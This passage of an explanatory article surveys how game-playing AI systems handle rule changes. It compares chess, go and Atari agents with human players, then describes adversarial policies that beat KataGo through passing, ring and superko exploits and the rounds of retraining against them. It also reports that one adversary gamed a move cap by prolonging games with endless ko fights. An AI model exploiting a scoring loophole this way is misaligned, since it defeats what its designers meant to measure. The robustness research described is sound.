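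Training also used mirror images of each game, so the agents trained on two or three positions had seen a few more, but most of the 49 positions were still new to them. A little variety in training made the network much more useful to the search.

### A chess network without search

Removing the search shows what a network can do alone. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to copy Stockfish's choice of move in about 525 million positions from online games. The transformer receives each position as a line of text and picks one of 1,968 possible moves. It has no list of legal moves, so unlike AlphaZero, it can make illegal ones.

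The team then tested the network on Chess960 and Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White still tries to checkmate Black, but Black wins by capturing every white piece. For each variant, the network played a tournament against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish (Fairy-Stockfish for Horde). It also played people and other programs on Lichess.

| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
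|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in tournament games | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Place among six players | Third | Fifth | Sixth |
| Tournament score | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Lichess rating | 1,550 | 1,571 | 1,178 |

The network usually chose legal moves, even in unfamiliar positions. Its first move was legal in 96.45% of the Chess960 starting positions, but this test is weaker than it sounds because the pawns start on their usual squares and their opening moves are legal however the back rank is arranged. Of its 925 legal first moves, 851 were pawn moves. In a harder test, using artificial positions with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal. This is good evidence that it had learned how the pieces move and had not just memorised common positions.

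Choosing good moves was much harder. In the knight positions, the network picked Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time. From the Chess960 starts, it moved the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares 72% of the time, while Stockfish did so only 28% of the time. Several first moves may be about equally good, so the network's choices were not necessarily mistakes, but it adapted its opening to the arrangement of the pieces much less than Stockfish did.

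The network fell from third to fifth in Chess960, and the tournament probably understates the game's difficulty. To vary the games, the team had full-strength Stockfish play the first ten moves for both sides, so the network skipped the phase that differs most from ordinary chess.

The network's Lichess ratings seem to show no loss in Chess960, and Mészáros and colleagues conclude that it played Chess960 almost as well as standard chess against that site's players. The comparison is doubtful because the opponents were so different. Their average rating was 1,572 in standard chess and 2,041 in Chess960, and the opponent was a person in 14% of the standard games but 57% of the Chess960 games. The two ratings also aren't equivalent, since the network was rated higher than 48.5% of players in standard chess at very fast time controls and 42.9% in Chess960.

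In Horde, the network won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. It did slightly better as Black, the side whose goal had changed, perhaps because capturing pieces is useful in both games and Black has the normal chess army. Black also has a slight advantage in Horde. A network copes better with a changed goal when its old habits still help it win, whereas in misère Hex they lead directly to defeat.

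This network is not superhuman at any form of chess, so its results don't show how much strength AlphaZero would lose. But stronger networks without search have also struggled with Chess960. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that a 9-million-parameter network was rated 2,054 in standard blitz but 1,539 in Chess960 against other programs. A 270-million-parameter network from the same study reached 2,750 in standard chess and dropped closer to amateur level in Chess960, according to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025).

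Leela Chess Zero, by contrast, did well against other engines at Chess960 after little training on that variant. Search is a likely reason, but the programs also differ in their training, and none of these studies tested the same network with and without search in both standard chess and Chess960.

### How far search can reach

An AlphaZero-style program with a correct simulator can punish an immediate blunder or find a short forced win under rules its network never trained on. Rules that take effect many moves later are harder to handle.

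With about 30 legal moves per position, there are 810,000 lines of four plies and about 24 million of five. At 60,000 positions per second, AlphaZero examines 3.6 million positions in a minute. If the network's guidance were useless, the search could cover every line of four plies in that time, but not every line of five. A computer 30 times as fast would add only one ply. Guided search looks much further ahead, but mainly along lines that were good in the old game.

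Some consequences of a rule change appear too many moves later for search to cover fully. In one of AlphaZero's main lines without castling, White's king reaches safety only on move 18. A search from the opening cannot follow every line that far, so it needs a value network that already evaluates king safety accurately when castling is illegal. The network trained on standard chess may do this fairly well, since an exposed king is dangerous in both games.

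Search helps least when the old knowledge is backwards, as in misère Hex, where 800 simulations per move could not save the transferred networks.

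## People and machines facing the same change

Tan and Motani's Tic-Tac-Toe agent went from winning every game to losing every game when one brick moved by one square. This weakness is peculiar to machines only if people cope better with similar changes. Nearly three decades before AlphaZero, psychologists found that skilled card players have trouble with them too.

### Bridge experts under new rules

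In an experiment published in 1989, Frensch and Sternberg modified the card game bridge and had experts and novices play it against a computer. Some changes were perceptual, altering what the players saw, and others altered the game's deeper structure. As Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet recount in *Inflexibility of Experts*, the deep changes gave experts more trouble than novices, while perceptual changes were the bigger problem for novices.

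Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as Mental Set*, says the new version had a different bidding procedure. The usual explanation is that experts bid largely by habit and a new procedure makes those habits misleading, while novices have few habits to break. Wiley cites a similar result from accounting, where experts were less likely than novices to correctly apply a tax law that ruled out some standard deductions, even though they had just read it.

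The bridge experts still outperformed the novices at the modified game. They started at a higher level, so their performance could drop more. For example, a player who drops from 90 points to 70 loses more than one who drops from 40 to 35, but is still much better than the other player. A study that reports only the size of the drop can therefore mislead readers about who copes better.

Bilalić and colleagues doubt that such experiments show experts to be inflexible. They argue that changing the rules creates a new game, in which a bridge expert is not an expert. The same argument would apply to a chess network that plays Horde badly. Its results at Horde would not count against its skill at chess, but the argument also implies that this skill is limited to one set of rules.

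### When the old solution still works

Bilalić and colleagues kept the ordinary rules of chess and gave players problems with two solutions, one familiar and the other better but less familiar. The familiar solution often stopped even experts from finding the better one, and it reduced their problem solving to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. The strongest players were the least affected.

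An earlier chess experiment by Saariluoma, described in the same paper, shows that difficulty alone did not explain why players missed the best solutions. Six players saw positions with both a familiar solution and a better one, and only 11% of their answers were the best solution, while 67% were the familiar one. A matched group of six saw nearly the same positions, but with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and 69% of their answers were the best solution.

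AlphaZero's search behaves in a loosely similar way. It takes much longer to try a strong new move if the familiar one still works. A rule change that makes an old habit second-best can therefore be harder to detect than one that stops it working.

People can show negative transfer even when the old method fails outright. In a classic experiment by Luchins, volunteers solved just a handful of puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all by the same long method. They then met a puzzle that only a shorter method could solve, and 64% of them failed it, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the practice puzzles.

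### Atari games made easier

Researchers often train agents on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, using the screen as input. The games' source code is not public, so *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes the games by overwriting the console's memory during play. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Setting the ten memory cells that hold the cars' colours to zero turns every car black.

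The method came partly from a suspicion about Pong, a simple form of table tennis. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can work out the ball's height by watching the opponent. Maps of the parts of the screen that influence the agent highlight the ball and both paddles, so they cannot show how the agent uses each one. Delfosse and colleagues instead made the opponent stand still after returning the ball, which removes the clue without making the game harder.

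The agents learned using PPO, a common method that adjusts a policy network according to the score. Each agent trained on 10 million frames, or about 46 hours of play at normal speed. At least three people per game also practised the original version, then played both the original and the changed version.

| Game and change | Agent, original game | Same agent, altered game | Agent trained on the altered game | People, original game | People, altered game |
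|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Boxing, player has one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

The agent's score fell in all nine altered games the team tested, while people's average score fell only in one-armed Boxing. But the agent still outscored people in one-armed Boxing, and its collapse in Pong only brought it down to roughly the level people scored at both before and after the change.

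In Kangaroo, the agent failed for a different reason. The player is a mother kangaroo who climbs to rescue her joey and can also score by punching monkeys. When the monkeys were removed, people walked safely to the joey, but the agent had never learned to do that. An agent trained on the enemy-free version from the start also scored 0, so the problem was that PPO failed to learn the rescue in either version, not that the game had changed.

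### Fifteen games, with people as the yardstick

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They tested trained agents on 17 games with 32 changes, most of which were meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. Most agents had trained on 200 million frames, or more than 900 hours of play.

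To test people, the team recruited volunteers online and assigned each one of 15 games, with at least eight people per game. The paper gives the total number of volunteers as 128 in one place and 134 in another. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 while the team recorded scores, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes.

The table shows typical scores for three of the agents before and after a change. DQN learns to estimate the value of each action. IMPALA, like PPO, adjusts its policy directly, but it uses a more complex network than most of the other agents.

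| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | The player's boxer turns red | 92 to −2 | 99 to −1 | 94 to −3 |
| Breakout | The paddle and ball turn red | 123 to 4 | 391 to 4 | 303 to 76 |
| Freeway | All the cars stand still | 27 to 0 | 31 to 8 | 33 to 35 |
| Bank Heist | Two police cars always chase the player | 1,064 to 0 | 1,062 to 0 | 388 to 0 |

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, including the first three in the table. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the altered version also awards more points for each robbery. They fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had a new layout, but less than any agent's score did. The few people in the 2024 study had improved on a new Ms. Pac-Man maze, so results for single games are not very stable.

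All six agents that learned from the screen lost much of their score in most of the games. IMPALA did best but lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. Its average over the larger set of changes was still higher than that of professional game testers on the original games.

The team also tested agents that receive information about the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture. Colour changes had little effect on these agents, but most gameplay changes still affected them. SCoBots, which choose actions by following a decision tree, a series of simple tests on the objects' properties, coped best. They lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

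Small details could change which agent looked robust. In another version of Freeway, where the cars stopped at the edge of the road, PPO's score rose to 39. IMPALA had crossed easily between stationary cars in the first version, but its score fell to 11 in this one.

To compare people with agents, Blüml and colleagues calculated the change in each player's lead over an agent that acts at random:

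change = [(A′ − R′) − (A − R)] / |A − R|

Here A is the player's score in the original game, R is the random agent's score, and the marks denote the altered game. Blüml and colleagues say that the measure does not show who plays better, and the Pong scores from 2024 are an example. The PPO agent and the people scored almost the same in the altered game, where a random agent scored −20.1. The random agent presumably does about as badly in the original game, and if so, the PPO agent's change is −79% and the people's is +23%. The paper's title is also broader than its claim, since a note on the first page defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to simplified tasks of this kind.

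### Practice, prior experience and search

Part of the human improvement probably came from practice. The human players tried the altered version last, after about half an hour on the original, and could keep learning during the final 15 minutes, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. People's scores rose even in Boxing and Breakout, where only the colours changed, which should not have made the game easier. A control group that kept playing the original would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

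The agents' habits were also far more set than the people's, because the agents had trained for 900 hours and the people for half an hour. Blüml and colleagues reasonably avoided professional players, since they wanted to measure how people adapt rather than how good they are at video games in general. The bridge experiment suggests that practised players would have lost more when the game changed, but it still seems very unlikely that 900 hours of Freeway would leave a person unable to walk past parked cars.

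People come to a game with years of other experience, so they know what a parked car is and that a boxer in a new colour is still the same boxer. An agent that has only played Boxing has seen its boxer in one colour, and nothing in its training indicates that the colour is irrelevant. Tan and Motani's network had the same problem with a brick that never moved during training. The Atari results are therefore strong evidence that training on one unchanging game produces brittle agents, but much weaker evidence about a network like KataGo's, whose training varied the rules.

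The Atari agents also did not use tree search and were not given the new rules. An AlphaZero-style program has both, which helps, but not enough for the Tic-Tac-Toe agent to cope with its rule change. Superhuman go programs that use search also lose to opponents that amateurs can beat, even when the rules are unchanged.

The fairest human comparison for such a program would be an expert in the same game. The grandmasters who tried chess without castling come closest, but those events did not measure how much strength each player lost.

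### People and language models learning new games

Language models come to a new game with broad knowledge from their training text. In this respect they are more like people than agents trained on only one game are. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared eight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they act, with 32 people who had learned new video games in a brain scanner.

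The games take place on a grid of coloured squares, and nobody tells the players the rules. They have to find out which squares they can push, which they should collect and which will kill them. Each person played six games of nine levels, with 60 seconds per level. The models received the colours and positions as text and could read their own earlier reasoning. They faced no time limit, but had to win a level twice in a row to reach the next one.

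On levels they solved, the models usually needed about as many steps as people to win for the first time. In a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, the median was 62 steps for people, 49 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 23,940 for an improved version of DQN, even though the team had tuned the DQN's settings separately for every game. EfficientZero learns a model of the game from scratch and plans with tree search, as MuZero does. Even with search, it needed far more experience than people once its warm-up training is included.

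These step counts leave out unsolved levels, so a player that solves only the easy ones looks better than it is. People won at least once on 75% of their levels. The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, did so on 65%, and the smallest, with 9 billion parameters, on 11%. But this comparison is unfair to the models. People moved on after a minute whether or not they had won, while a model that got stuck early never reached the later levels, and those were all counted as failures.

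DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 65% to 18% when the team switched off its written reasoning. Programs other than language models can also learn these games quickly. EMPA, an older program that keeps an explicit list of hypotheses about the rules, solved 64% of its levels, but its designers had specified in advance what kinds of rule were possible.

People made better use of their first win on a level, needing a median of 32 steps for each later win, compared with 45 to 88 for the models. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even after describing a shorter one in their reasoning. The larger Qwen models did this less often, and DeepSeek's models almost never did.

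In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) studied people over many games. Their 32 participants, who included master's and doctoral students, each played at least 11 games of Four in a Row, Othello on a 6×6 board, or CircleCat, in which the player builds walls to trap a cat. Each game has a tempting but short-sighted strategy. In Othello, for example, beginners like to flip as many discs as they can, which may leave them with few good moves later.

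The researchers used search or a similar calculation to find positions where the tempting move was clearly poor, then measured how often players chose a better one. People generally moved away from the short-sighted strategies within their first ten games. Between their early and final games, 10 of the 11 Othello players improved in critical positions, and all 9 CircleCat players got better at blocking the cat's escape routes.

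Guo and colleagues then tested four language-model agents designed to learn from experience, for instance by saving lessons from one game to use in the next. The agents improved at times, but the gains were uneven and often disappeared. In Four in a Row, an agent might correctly identify a threat it had to block but then miscalculate where its piece would land. Others recorded sound advice, such as keeping plenty of moves available in Othello, but didn't use it to reject bad moves. Nearly all the human players improved, though these results are rough because only 9 to 12 people played each game.

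Both 2026 studies test how players learn a new game, which is easier in one respect than adapting to a changed one, because players have no old rule to unlearn. Botos and colleagues note that their later levels add rules but never contradict earlier ones, and they recommend games in which a safe object becomes deadly or the effect of collecting something reverses. Their game Helper already does this in part, since the player at first has to feed other characters but wins some later levels by eating the food.

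## Go programs beaten under unchanged rules

A rule change hurts a trained network largely by leading to positions that were rare in its training. An opponent can also create such positions under the ordinary rules, by making moves that no strong player would choose. These positions seldom arise in self-play, because both sides are the same strong program. Researchers have used this weakness to build Go programs that win most of their games against KataGo but lose to human beginners.

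There were good reasons to think that attempts to beat superhuman go programs would fail. An idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Self-play in practice doesn't guarantee this, and it can cycle between strategies in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one option and loses to another. But Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real games have fewer of these cycles at high levels of skill. If so, anyone who can beat a superhuman go program should easily beat amateurs.

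### Training an opponent for one network

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies against the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022. An adversarial policy is a player trained only to beat one fixed opponent, called the victim. The team could run KataGo's frozen network on any position but could not see its weights. During a game, the adversary could only place stones and pass, like any other player.

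The adversary is an AlphaZero-style program with its own network and search. Its network starts with random weights and is much smaller than KataGo's, which needs nearly 50 times as much computation per position. The adversary trains by playing against KataGo instead of itself, and it learns only from its own moves because the aim is to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

The search also works differently. An ordinary AlphaZero-style search uses the program's own network to choose moves for both players. The adversary's search does this only on its own turns:

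- On the adversary's turn, the simulation follows the move with the highest score, as usual.
- On KataGo's turn, the simulation draws a move at random, using the priors from KataGo's policy network as the probabilities.

The search can therefore find a move that would fail against the best reply but works against the reply KataGo is likely to make. It models KataGo as a player that doesn't search, so it underestimates KataGo's strength when KataGo does search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

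A network with random weights would lose every game against a strong opponent, so the team started each adversary against an earlier, weaker KataGo network and moved on to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half of its games. For the strongest adversary, they then repeatedly doubled KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

### The passing exploit

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The team estimated that KataGo plays at the level of a weak professional without search. The adversary had trained for about 20 GPU-days (days of computation on one Nvidia V100 graphics card), or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

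The adversary takes one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo is far stronger. A human player would consider the scattered stones dead and KataGo the winner. But when KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, which ends the game. The computer rules score the board as it stands, so KataGo gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The adversary wins because its corner contains none of KataGo's stones and counts in full.

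KataGo passed and lost in 247 of a sample of 250 games. After its last move, its value network always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and it predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by about 86. An earlier KataGo network without search lost every game in the same way to a script that played random legal moves.

One could object that KataGo lost on a technicality, since two people would have agreed to remove the dead stones and KataGo would have won easily. It may simply have learned to pass when a person would.

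Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off KataGo's optional settings for human-style play. The matches used a modified version of the Tromp-Taylor rules that removes dead stones only when the groups around them could never be captured, even if those groups' owner passed on every turn. KataGo lost under these rules, which the team had configured it to use and which were at least as common in its training as any other set.

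The reply settles whether the exploit was fair, and it makes the exploit more relevant to rule changes. The network had the scoring rule in its input and still valued these positions as if the dead stones would disappear. But the exploit is poor evidence of a weakness in go as people play it, and it stops working when KataGo searches a little. The adversary won 15% of games when KataGo used 8 visits, or 88% with the more accurate search, and it could no longer exploit KataGo at 32 visits.

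The team also blocked the exploit by forbidding KataGo to pass while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. The ban weakened KataGo only slightly in ordinary play. With 2,048 visits per move, the restricted version won 461 of 1,000 games against the unrestricted one.

However, the ban created a new weakness. In a standoff called a seki, whoever plays first loses their stones, so both players should leave it alone. In one such position, KataGo wins by 8.5 points if it may pass, but loses by 25.5 under the ban because it has to play into the standoff. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs.

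### The cyclic exploit

The team then trained a new adversary against the version of KataGo that could not pass early. This adversary exploited a different and much more serious weakness, and its attack also works when KataGo may pass freely.

The adversary begins by placing a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a closed ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside, and the ring begins to run out of liberties. KataGo could still save the ring, usually by capturing the small group inside, but plays elsewhere until it is too late. The adversary then captures the whole ring and wins by a large margin.

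In a game that an expert on the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10, and it could have rescued the ring as late as move 189. The expert thought someone with only a few months' experience of go might have found the rescue. In most of these games, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
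|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

In the first two rows, KataGo was under the passing ban. Without the ban, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. The figures based on 50 games could easily be off by ten percentage points. KataGo is already much stronger than any person at 4,096 visits, and the adversary used only 600.

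Training the adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimate is 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the figure at 10%, based on a higher estimate of KataGo's training computation. An earlier version of the adversary, with about half the training, won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

The adversary plays go badly. A member of the team who was new to the game beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the go server KGS, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's grade. In these games its search assumed that its opponent was KataGo, which put it at some disadvantage, but the team doubts an accurate model of its human opponents would have helped much.

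### People using the same trick

Kellin Pelrine, the go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each was searching with 100,000 visits. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone else, and beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, a head start that would make a human professional almost unbeatable. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, SAI and FineArt, a Chinese program.

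The adversary itself transferred less well, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo with no further training. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, while Pelrine could adjust to his opponent's play.

Pelrine's wins rule out the possibility that the exploit depends on an exact pattern of stones, which a person could hardly have reproduced in game after game. He needed only the general plan. Image classifiers, by contrast, often fail on pictures with tiny, carefully calculated changes that a person cannot see.

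### Why KataGo misjudges a ring

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that the error comes from how information spreads through the network. Each layer passes information between neighbouring points, so a count of liberties can travel around the ring of stones and return to where it started. If nothing marks those liberties as already counted, the network counts them again and rates the ring as far safer than it is.

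Wang and colleagues found evidence that the ring shape itself matters. They took positions with a ring and changed a stone or two to break it, without changing the best moves or the safety of any group. Many KataGo networks rated the two versions very differently. Inside the network, the difference was most visible in a few of the 256 channels at the 26th layer. The same channels changed when KataGo later trained on positions with rings. This shows where the misjudgment appears, but its cause may lie in earlier layers.

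Earlier weaknesses had been easier to fix. Go programs have trouble with ladders, long zigzag chases across the board that beginners learn to read. Because KataGo's developers knew about this problem, they could solve it by giving the network each ladder's outcome as an extra input. But rings are rare in normal play, and nobody on the team knew that go programs misjudged them until the adversary started winning.

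### How far search helps

Search is a partial defence against the cyclic exploit. The team chose ten games that KataGo had lost and went back to the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo had originally used 1,600 visits and chosen a losing move every time. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

More search does not fully solve the problem because almost every position it examines still contains the ring, so the estimates share an error that averaging cannot remove. A simulation corrects them only if it runs far enough to capture the ring.

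The adversary could therefore gain by making the capture happen later. In games it won against KataGo with 1,600 visits, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 6.4 moves before it. In games that the fully trained adversary won against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and gave KataGo 1 billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

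A search of 10 million visits already takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. In practice, search means that an attack takes more compute to train, and it helps the program avoid the shallower traps, but the program still needs a value network that can correctly judge a ring of stones.

### Other attacks from the same period

Timbers and colleagues (2022) had used a similar method against a private copy of AlphaZero. Their opponent also searched with the victim's policy network, and won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimated that victim's strength from its results against programs of known strength. Their estimates range from about the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman, so Timbers and colleagues' result alone did not establish that a superhuman program was vulnerable.

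Lan and colleagues (2022) altered the board instead of training an opponent. They found pairs of moves that barely changed KataGo's estimate at 800 visits but led it to play badly with fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues consider this a less realistic threat for two reasons. The network also takes recent moves as input, and in these tests those moves implied that KataGo had just made a poor move. An attacker who could force KataGo to make a particular move would also have much easier ways to win.

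Artificial positions are still useful for finding blind spots. The team built one in which Black has several separate groups and can win with a simple plan. Whenever White plays between two of the groups, Black joins those two. If White plays elsewhere, Black joins any other two. When KataGo played both sides of this position, Black lost 40% of the time, presumably because one mistake in a long sequence of moves ruins the plan.

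The team acknowledges that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, used an automated search to find situations that a strong football-playing agent handled badly.

### The gift exploit

By the end of 2023, KataGo had trained for a year on positions designed to correct its errors with rings. Tseng and colleagues attacked the newest network and found an exploit that does not use a ring. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, well above the 64 or so at which that network becomes superhuman. Training the adversary took about 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

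In these games, KataGo makes a move that lets the adversary capture two of its stones for nothing. KataGo then needs to recapture one stone, but the superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier board position. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead comes back to life, and KataGo loses.

KataGo had trained under superko, and its input marks the points where superko forbids a move. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without superko, so failing to follow that rule cannot be the whole explanation.

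However, the exploit casts doubt on the developers' expectation that a network trained under simple ko would need no modification to handle a ban on this kind of sequence. They may be right about ordinary games, but a network trained under superko still misplayed the situation when an opponent set it up deliberately.

More search protects KataGo better against this exploit than against rings. The exploit works only if KataGo looks far enough ahead to favor the gift but not far enough to see the bad result, which is always only a few moves away. The adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits. Pelrine reproduced the exploit against KataGo without search but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits.

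The adversary also exploited a loophole in its own training. The researchers had capped games at 900 moves and scored unfinished games as they stood. The adversary learned to prolong games with endless ko fights, until 59% of them reached the limit. When the researchers counted every such game as a loss for the adversary, the share fell to 22%, and a harsher penalty brought it to zero. The adversary could adapt to the new scoring because it was still training, while KataGo kept making the same mistake because its weights were frozen.

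### Training on the known attack

KataGo's developers responded to the cyclic exploit in December 2022. Wu spent several hours selecting positions with rings, and about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from them. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found new versions of the exploit.

This worked against the original adversary, whose win rate fell to nearly zero over the next five months. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary on the improved KataGo for about 1,150 GPU-days. The fine-tuned adversary won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, still by capturing rings, but its win rate against the old network dropped from 97% to 56%.

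Tseng and colleagues trained a new cyclic adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary and the gift adversary to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all of its roughly 200 games. The team then trained another adversary, which builds a bigger, longer ring. It won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

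Training that last attack took 9% as much computation as training KataGo, counting the older adversary it started from. The extra training alone took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of KataGo's computation. Pelrine learned this version of the attack and beat the December 2023 network with it on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The previous version had taken him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits.

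### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Even if each fix stops only the latest attack, many rounds of attack and defence might eventually stop all attacks. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training KataGo and an adversary in turn, starting with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

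KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each new adversary, and it kept its defences against all the earlier ones. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though each adversary was a very weak player, and the next adversary usually found another way to beat it. The attackers used about 18 times as much computation as the defender over the nine rounds, so the computation needed to find new attacks limited how many rounds the team could run.

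The adversary from the final round won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The team also trained two new adversaries that had never faced KataGo's intermediate versions, since a real attacker would have access only to the finished program. One leaves many of its own stones open to capture while it builds a ring around KataGo's strongest connections. The other passes on its first few turns. They won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only about 5% at 4,096.

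The defence therefore made programs harder to attack, mainly those that search a lot. It also weakened their normal play. The 2022 network, which had none of this training, beat the defended version in 66% of ordinary games at 4,096 visits.

### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to the trick probably all used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the board. Wu's explanation suggested that this design might cause the weakness. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so it might recognise a ring.

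Tseng and colleagues trained a go program that uses a vision transformer, a transformer for image-like input, entirely through self-play. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

The original cyclic adversary had never played against a transformer, but it won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer became more vulnerable as it grew stronger during training.

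A network with only 16 layers might be too shallow to follow a ring around a large board. To test this, the team built a ring on an 11×11 board, where there is much less to follow. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When the team moved one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. This is good evidence that convolution is not the sole cause, though a much deeper transformer might still do better.

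The table shows how the main new attacks did against each defence. The last column compares the adversary's total training, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, with the training of the program it attacked.

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
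| Ring and gift positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Final round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | New adversary, many exposed stones | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | New adversary, early passes | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The figure for the transformer is so high because that program had little training. Fine-tuning the adversary against it took 409 GPU-days, while training the program took 563.

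### Why the defences did not carry over

A person who knows how to answer one cyclic attack can answer the rest, even though the rings differ in size, position and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that KataGo's training did not give it this general understanding. Each defence taught it to handle the rings it had practised on, but a modest variation defeated it again.

Changing the type of network did not help, so the researchers suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays copies of itself faces opponents with the same flaws. If both sides wrongly evaluate a ring of stones as safe, neither tries to capture it, and the error persists through millions of games. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by training an equally strong go program with a very different method.

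The team suggests several other approaches. Finding attacks faster would let a program train against many more of them. Training against a varied population of opponents, as some programs for other games do, might uncover rings without anyone pointing them out. A program could also keep learning while it is in use. All the victims in these studies had frozen weights, so they could lose to the same trick repeatedly, whereas a professional would look out for it after losing to it twice.

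### KataGo since May 2024

The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, and KataGo has trained a great deal since then. The win rates above are therefore not reliable estimates of the odds of beating it today.

KataGo's *Extra Networks* page indicates that training to correct blind spots continued through 2025. It also warns that neural networks for go are still weaker than usual when very large groups are in danger, and that small networks have the most trouble. The page gives no results against adversaries, so it doesn't show how much progress the developers had made.

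The experimental vision transformer's losses suggest that KataGo's recent move to transformers will not remove the weakness by itself. However, KataGo's networks have been trained on rings for years and the vision transformer never was, so its 78% loss rate is a poor guide to how well KataGo's transformers will do.

### From strange positions to changed rules

None of these studies tested KataGo under a new rule of go, so they do not show how much strength it would lose. An adversary is also trained to find the worst case, often for hundreds of GPU-days. Rule variants are not designed to defeat a particular network, and most would probably weaken KataGo's play less.

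A variant can make rare positions common by accident. Suppose a form of go changed only the starting position, as Chess960 does for chess, so that games began with several rings of stones on the board. The 2022 version of KataGo would probably have misjudged many of these games from the first move, even without an adversary. This weakness didn't show in its excellent results in ordinary go, because ordinary games hardly ever contain a ring.

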